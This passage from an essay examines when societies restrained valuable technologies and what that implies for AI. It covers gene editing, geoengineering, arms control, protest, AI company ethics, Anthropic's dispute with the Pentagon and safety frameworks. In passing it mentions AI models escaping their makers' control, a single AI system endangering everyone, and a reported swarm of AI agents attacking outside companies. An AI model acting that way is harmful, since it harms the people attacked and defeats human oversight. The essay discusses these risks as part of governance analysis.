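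Medical demand is also low. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The number is higher elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples are at risk of passing on sickle cell disease, but they are unlikely to be the customers these investors have in mind. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that the real use of heritable editing was enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

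Scientists doubt that gene editing could raise intelligence much, which depends on a great many genes and on upbringing. If it ever could, parents as well as companies would face competitive pressure. Hurlbut expects that many parents would use it reluctantly, because other people's children had it. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want governments to act before then. In an article summarised by *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), they call for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, which would also make it harder for a company to escape one country's ban by moving to another.

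## What distinguished the cases where restraint held

Governments have mostly kept their promises to phase out CFCs and ban blinding laser weapons. The Soviet Union broke its promise not to develop biological weapons, and the United States built the hydrogen bomb over its own advisers' objections. These cases differ in so many ways that anyone can pick the ones that suit an argument. A few researchers have tried to compare such cases more systematically, usually with AI in mind.

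### Delayed and abandoned technologies

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects technologies that people delayed or dropped. Many of the delays had nothing to do with ethics. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine.

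The abandoned projects bear more directly on restraint. Between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes reached serious consideration, and governments abandoned most of them. America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans to use radioactive dust as a weapon. Maas attributes a few of the abandoned projects to real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, and others to cost, a quarrel between departments or a belief that the project would not work.

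The essay was a work in progress and gives most cases a single clause, so its explanations need checking. It credits treaties with ending America's Vietnam-era attempts to control the weather, but *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) reports that the main operation stopped in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed it and five years before the treaty against such methods. The list also includes an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but America put them there in 1963 and lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

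### Geoengineering

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a stricter test. It looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

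The geoengineering case concerns spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the cost of side effects such as weaker solar power at about $100 billion or less. The benefit would be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Even on the least favourable of these figures, the benefit is about nine times the cost, though this leaves out dangers that nobody can yet price, such as shifts in rainfall.

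No government has tried solar geoengineering. AI Impacts says this is because governments will not act without outdoor experiments, funders rarely pay for experiments that most climate scientists oppose, and environmental groups fight the few that scientists propose. Until 2006 researchers published only one or two papers a year on the subject. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued publicly for research, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

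Campaigners helped stop two outdoor solar geoengineering experiments. The British SPICE project postponed its test in September 2011, partly because it expected opposition, and cancelled it the next year. Its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, since some of the engineers had applied for a patent. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the project. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024. Opponents have since turned to legislation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to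 ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

The trillions in worldwide benefits make the temptation look greater than it was for any single government. AI Impacts estimates a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the worldwide benefit. That estimate is based on what such countries now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it, so it may be too low for 2050. A bigger problem with using this case as evidence about competition is that geoengineering has hardly any of the competitive pressure that drives an arms race. If China cooled the planet, America would be cooler too, so a government that waits for someone else to do it loses nothing to its rivals and saves the cost.

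### Nuclear power

Neighbouring countries with the same technology have made opposite choices about nuclear power. When AI Impacts compared them in 2023, France got 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last in April 2023. According to one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half the German plants led to $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, plus 1,100 early deaths from air pollution, while the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year.

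America never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts calculates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to cheaper nuclear plants would save $16 billion a year. The direct saving almost disappears when nuclear is compared with natural gas, which has replaced much of that coal. AI Impacts could not establish whether campaigners had meant the rules to stop construction or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

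The contrast between France and Italy is good evidence that politics can decide whether a country uses a valuable technology. Still, Italy can buy French electricity, and neither country threatens the other by running a power station.

The AI race is now weakening this restraint. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a campaigning document, argues that the nuclear revival serves almost exclusively AI's demand for electricity. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) accuses the revival's promoters of undermining nuclear safety rules for the sake of an AI arms race.

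In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its three cases is that it's unclear who could have kept the value, so the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. For example, challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer may not have earned much more. The ethics boards that review such trials get the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit for lives saved.

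### How much did protest matter?

Harrison estimated, in percentage points, how much protest raised the chance of each outcome. Protest here includes public advocacy as well as marches.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's balloon test called off | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
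| President Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| SPICE called off | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter CFC treaty, 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear programme | 1–15 |

Genetically modified crops are the most interesting comparison with AI, because powerful companies wanted to sell them and no accident had shown them to be dangerous. European opinion turned against them within about three years, and governments stopped approving new ones. Europe still imports modified crops, so the restraint applied mainly to its own farmers.

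These numbers are one person's judgments after two to five hours of reading on each case. Harrison acknowledges this and discloses having taken part in AI protests. A more serious weakness is that Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked. Without failed campaigns for comparison, the list cannot show why the others succeeded.

Harrison first measured influence as 100 percent minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this treats the outcome as certain once people protested. If a ban had a 40 percent chance without protest and a 60 percent chance with it, the original formula would credit protest with 60 points, although protest added only 20. Harrison accepted the objection and changed the definition.

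Even the corrected figure is easy to misread. People who ask whether protest caused a ban usually want to know how likely it is that the ban would not have happened without protest. If protest never backfires, that probability in this example is 20 divided by 60, or one in three. For unlikely outcomes, it can be much larger than the percentage-point gain. If protest raised a treaty's chances from 1 percent to 11 percent, the gain was only 10 points, but if governments then signed the treaty, they very probably would not have done so without protest. Harrison's low figures for treaties therefore do not mean that protesters deserve little credit for those treaties.

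### Which cases people remember

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember arms races better than weapons that were never built. When people come across an abandoned project, they are tempted to assume it could never have worked.

Records of AI projects have the same gap. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Developers had already deployed 85 percent of them, and had dropped only 5 percent at the proposal stage. Companies surely reject far more ideas than that in meetings, but rejected ideas rarely cause incidents, so few are recorded.

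People who collect examples of restraint make the opposite mistake by looking for abandoned technologies, many of which deserved to be abandoned. Maas's list includes Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, which seems far more powerful than any military target required.

One way to reduce both biases is to start with a list made before the results were known. The Hague conference of 1899 adopted three bans on weapons. Germany got round the ban on gas shells within sixteen years. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons lasted only five years, and aircraft bombed cities in both world wars. Armies have mostly kept to the third, on bullets that expand inside the body. President Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear powers also came before the results were known, and it was far too gloomy. These few cases prove little, but they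 suggest that restraint is more than a fluke but can't be counted on.

### The cases side by side

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied both failed and successful attempts at arms control. They concluded that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and usually give military value more weight. Agreements are also more likely to succeed when the rule is clear, countries can check each other's compliance, and only a few countries need to agree.

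The table also applies similar conditions to civil technologies. "Breach shows" means outsiders could notice if someone broke the limit. "Little to gain" means a rival who carried on would get little advantage over those who stopped. "Early" means before many people relied on the technology.

| Case | Harm already seen | Few producers | Substitute | Breach shows | Little to gain | Early | Organised campaign | Same rule for rivals | Result |
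|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Broken |
| Gas between Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Failed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
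| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Five members left |
| Factory hours, 1847 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | At home | Held |
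| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Edited babies, from 2015 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | One known breach |
| Geoengineering | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Held so far |
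| German nuclear power, from 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Held |

Many of these entries are debatable. Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, so it is tempting to decide that rivals never had much to gain in the cases where restraint held. Sixteen cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions.

With those reservations, restraint held only where no rival could clearly gain much by carrying on, breaches came to light, and someone organised a campaign. A substitute was nearly always available in these cases, but also in most of the cases where restraint failed.

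Biological weapons show how much one missing condition can matter. The Soviet Union had little to gain from them, but it could hide them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the biological weapons treaty's lack of inspections to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of the skills, and research that has both peaceful and military uses. All three factors also apply to AI. Nuclear weapons are easier to check, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international agreements with verification requirements.

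Wherever restraint held, either people had already seen the harm or few of them yet depended on the technology. Either condition seems to make up for the absence of the other. Mill owners would hardly have accepted shorter hours because of a danger nobody had seen. The ban on blinding lasers came early enough that no army had to give up weapons it was already using.

Having few producers helped less than one might expect. Britain limited working hours in a great many mills because inspectors could visit them, while the two superpowers could not agree to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Restraint also held in some cases where rivals were not bound equally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner even though no rule stopped Concorde.

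### How well AI fits

AI's broad commercial use makes restraint less likely, because businesses, armies and ordinary people already rely on it. It is too late for an early limit on AI as a whole, but perhaps not for one on models far more capable than today's, which nobody depends on yet. Peter Barnett's plan in *The Closing Window* uses this distinction. Governments would ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, but people could keep using existing models, which would substitute for the ones companies had to forgo.

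The concentrated supply of chips is the feature of AI that most favors restraint. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the concentration of chip-making as a large part of what makes monitoring feasible, and would prohibit research into new ways of making untracked chips. But chips are spreading to more countries, through smuggling as well as ordinary sales. A limit on computing would also be a much more complicated rule than "no gas", because it would have to keep falling as the computing needed for a given ability falls. Estimates of that decline in *The Closing Window* range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

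Software is far harder to control once it exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Inspectors could watch America destroy its last chemical weapons, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. A limit on dangerous models therefore has to take effect before anyone trains them.

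AI's risks are also more uncertain than those of nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on "giant AI experiments", and developers carried on. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Its model explains the choice well. People can learn about a technology by waiting or by building it, but waiting delays the benefits, and they cannot undo what they have built. Its judgment of the letter is less convincing, because a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. The paper also dates from June 2026, and by September a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, the kind of visible harm that AI had lacked.

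The greatest obstacle to restraint in AI may be that each stage of development is profitable. Maas observes that people found it easier to abandon projects that took years and had no profitable uses along the way. Each new AI model, by contrast, brings in customers and investors who help pay for the next. AI Impacts expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than builders of nuclear power stations could. Governments also see no natural stopping point. In an extract reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no such plateau for AI.

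AI falls furthest short on the condition that best separates the successes from the failures, unless rivals come to believe, as Grace does, that winning might destroy the winner too. Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers, but AI Impacts points out that a single AI system might be enough to endanger everyone.

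### Where the analogies fail

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies and found no complete match. Nuclear controls would be a useful model if dangerous AI needed scarce equipment that inspectors could track, and if governments agreed about the danger. The internet's designers could leave most of its rules to private bodies because nobody thought it threatened lives, but many people think AI does.

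Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the case closest to AI in one respect, because the technology that matters in both is software. For about two decades the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. The deliberately weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that outlasted the policy. Vermeer takes this as a warning against any plan that depends on controlling software.

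The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 were a small group who broadly agreed about the risks, whereas AI researchers lack such agreement. Vermeer also describes genetic engineering as having no military use. That description depends on treating biological weapons as a separate subject, because the Soviet biological weapons programme used genetic engineering.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, and most of those analyses stress its limits. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear work. Uranium is also easier to detect than chips, which are not radioactive, and it can't be copied the way a model can.

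Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. The Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against asking a rival to accept an agreement that preserves one country's lead. That is fair, but a warning drawn from a single case deserves as much caution as an encouraging example.

### Is AI more like electricity?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI work, expects AI to spread whatever people do to stop it. In *The Coming Wave* he mostly compares it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. For these, he writes, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and China refused British manufactures, but both eventually gave in, as Japan did. By Harrison's account, Suleyman is not reassured by weapons treaties either.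 He thinks countries routinely break the bans on chemical weapons, and he sees only nuclear weapons as a possible exception, because they are extremely hard to build.

Harrison replies that a delay can matter even if it ends. By Suleyman's own date, the Ottomans resisted the printing press for more than 250 years after Gutenberg, and people who want time to make AI safe would settle for a much shorter delay. Harrison also points out that individual tinkerers developed much of early electricity, whereas a handful of very rich companies build the leading AI models.

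That second difference both helps and hinders restraint, because governments can find a handful of companies more easily than thousands of tinkerers, but the companies can afford more lobbyists. Another reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that none of the industries in Harrison's cases was willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison pointed to German nuclear power, where a 2010 law extending the life of the reactors was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. The government reversed the policy the following year.

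Campaigns changed how companies supplied electricity, though Suleyman is probably right that none could have kept it out of the world for good. Electric companies had resisted burying their cables for years. Then in 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of overhead wires in Manhattan, in front of a lunchtime crowd. After the public outcry, the city began cutting down dangerous wires, and New Yorkers got their electricity from underground.

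## Ethics inside AI companies

New York's electric companies gave way to outside pressure. AI companies also have critics among their own employees, and most of the large ones have published ethical principles and hired people to apply them. These principles and staff matter most when a rival's actions put a cautious company at a disadvantage.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built a chatbot by 2020, but that executives would not release it because it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks and opened it to the public in March 2023. According to the New York Times, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release, and their manager, Jen Gennai, took the recommendation out of their report.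 Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that the edits had also added some risks to the report.

Google's earlier caution may have been partly commercial, since a chatbot could have drawn people away from the search pages where the company sells advertising. The reviewers could not delay Bard once a rival had released a chatbot, but they did influence how Google released it. Google said these internal debates were why it released Bard only as a limited experiment.

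### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language or setting up ethics bodies for appearance, without letting them affect decisions. Google faced the charge in March 2019, when it announced an outside ethics council that would meet four times a year and could not veto anything. It dissolved the council about a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one member.

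The charge doesn't fit the Bard reviewers, who took their work seriously and lost. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a separate term, "ethics suppression", for such cases, in which a company has real ethical oversight, perhaps sincerely meant, that has little effect on what it builds or releases. Reviewers may only be able to advise. A tight release date may leave them too little time to investigate, or several departments may share responsibility so that nobody has to answer an objection.

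Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, including company policies, executives' statements and journalism. He coded the documents by hand under five headings: what ethics structures existed, whether they could change a decision, how strong the competition was, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened. He counted something as a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

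Frimpong found that all four companies had visible ethics structures with less authority than their prominence suggested. He cites the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google and the resignations of safety staff at OpenAI. One of those who resigned, Jan Leike, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. Frimpong says Meta tended to respond to problems after releasing its Llama models instead of intervening during development.

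Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone and had no interviews or internal records. A bigger weakness is that he chose only companies that faced strong competition and had had a public controversy over ethics, so he had no company or period with less competition or controversy for comparison. The study therefore cannot show that competition caused the loss of authority. Google parted with Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots.

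He found little open conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as a company at risk. Stronger evidence of that risk came in 2023, when the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people. In a recorded meeting in 2020, a vice-president had told the team that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI.

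Frimpong's practical advice depends on whether the commitment to ethics is sincere. Exposing hypocrisy may embarrass a company that is only pretending, but a sincere ethics team needs the power to delay a release, a minimum period for testing, and managers who are not also responsible for the product.

### Do codes of ethics change engineers' decisions?

A written code of ethics might help if engineers made bad decisions because they had not thought about the ethics. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the ACM, the largest professional society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each ending in an ethical decision. They showed some participants the code and told them to consider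 it, while a control group received neither the code nor the instruction.

The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. But with 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and reading a code once is different from working under it for years. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody risked a job or a deadline. Codes may work mainly by giving an engineer who already objects something to cite when a manager insists, and an experiment in which people answer alone can't detect that. Google's employees used written principles in roughly this way in 2018, but they first had to get the company to write them.

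### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google employees learned in early 2018 that the company was working on it, several thousand signed a letter stating that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other work with the armed forces.

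Google's decision to give up the contract is about as clear a case of influence as the history of AI offers. Managers had wanted the contract, and internal emails that journalists obtained suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. No technical failure or loss of funding explains the decision. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles. That withdrawal is weaker evidence, because Google also lacked some of the security certifications.

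The employees' protest changed who built the technology and what Google's own AI was used for, but it did not stop Maven. Other companies, notably the data firm Palantir, took over the work, and by 2024 American officers were using the system to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer names forbidden uses.

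The labor market had changed along with the competition. In 2018 Google was struggling to hire enough AI researchers, and a dozen resignations alarmed it. By 2024 it had laid off thousands of people, and when employees held sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, it dismissed about 50 of them. A threat to resign has less influence when the company can easily replace the employee or is already cutting jobs.

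Google now openly sells AI to the armed forces. In December 2025 the Defense Department made Google's Gemini the first model on its new AI platform for military and civilian staff. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. The records show that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have close ties to the military, though Anthropic was by then in court against the Defense Department.

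### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was an eager military supplier and the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber work. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 26 February, Dario Amodei refused to allow two uses (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

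One use Amodei feared was mass surveillance of people in the United States. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out such surveillance.

The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The objection to these was mainly practical. Amodei thought they might one day be vital to national defence but that current models were too unreliable, and he had offered to help improve them.

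The department threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. That law lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman had said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could decide it.

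The day after Amodei's refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement to work on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published is less absolute than that list.

| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI's contract contains |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance at home, even if legal | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
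| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | AI may not direct them where law or department policy requires human control |
| General rule | Any other use in the contract | All lawful purposes |

The weapons clause forbids only what the government's own rules forbid, and those rules do not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, not on the weapon, keeping control of its safety software, and keeping its security-cleared staff involved. It also says the contract refers to the laws as they stood when it was signed, so its limits would still apply if those laws were later loosened.

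OpenAI's contract did not at first ban the use of bought data. OpenAI added the ban on 2 March, four days after Amodei had made that loophole public. OpenAI called the addition a clarification and might have asked for it anyway, but the timing and the content both suggest that Amodei's argument improved a competitor's contract. OpenAI also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

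The government did so regardless. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size, but the designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. In September officials expected to have moved all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the military needed about seven months to replace a supplier that had refused it, and Amodei had offered to help it avoid any interruption.

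Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

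On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, any company that openly limits how the armed forces use its product risks exclusion from defence work, so companies would have more to lose by refusing in future.

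A rival's willingness to sell made the government's threat credible, but most of the punishment came from the government itself, as the customer. The outcome fits fairly well with the premise that a company that holds back alone suffers for it and prevents little. But that premise leaves out that Anthropic kept its position despite the consequences, and that OpenAI wrote similar limits into its contract when it could have offered none.

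### What the safety frameworks allow

On 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, since 2023 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

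The text now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it relaxed its promise. It did so because it expected rivals to race.

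The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could do the work of all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to argue convincingly that not even a leading state could steal them or use them to cause a catastrophe. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, extensive monitoring of its internal work, and externally reviewed reports. In an appendix, it commits to following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

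That conditional promise is one company's offer of coordinated restraint, which is sensible in a stag hunt. But it requires the company to have some way of becoming confident about what the others will do, and the old pledge did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers the loss of the old pledge serious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists among the abandoned commitments one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place.

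When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and that the revision no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

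If every leading developer had OpenAI's clause and honoured it, none could be the first to relax, since each would have to wait for another to release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But one careless developer without such a clause could allow the others to relax their requirements, and staying more protective than a company with almost no safeguards is not very demanding.

How much harm that would do depends on the kind of risk. If anyone can already download a model that helps make a weapon, blocking the same help in another model protects few people. But each additional model that might escape its makers' control adds a danger of its own, whatever the rival has released.

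In the same week, Anthropic abandoned a promise because of what rivals might do and kept two others at real expense. It lost a customer by refusing to let an army use Claude for surveillance, but the refusal did not slow its research, whereas an open-ended pause could have left it behind other leading AI developers. Anthropic has since postponed a training run though no rule required it to, so it still shows some restraint, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to a written commitment to pause.

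### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can raise standards as well as lower them, because a company that behaves responsibly can make its rivals copy it. He calls this the "race to the top". The pressure can come from recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down, and from customers and journalists. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that a company has published, and the public can supervise the industry better if companies explain the risks in detail. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

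The best evidence for this theory is the spread of the safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and Google DeepMind followed the next spring. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, credits the frameworks with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The British and South Korean governments also persuaded 16 companies to promise such frameworks in May 2024, so some of those companies might have written one without Anthropic's example. Still, a voluntary practice became a legal duty for rivals within about two years.

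Companies also copied one another in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI and Google made their safeguards conditional on what rivals did in early 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause a year later. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment likewise tended to repeat a rival's last move, whether careful or reckless.

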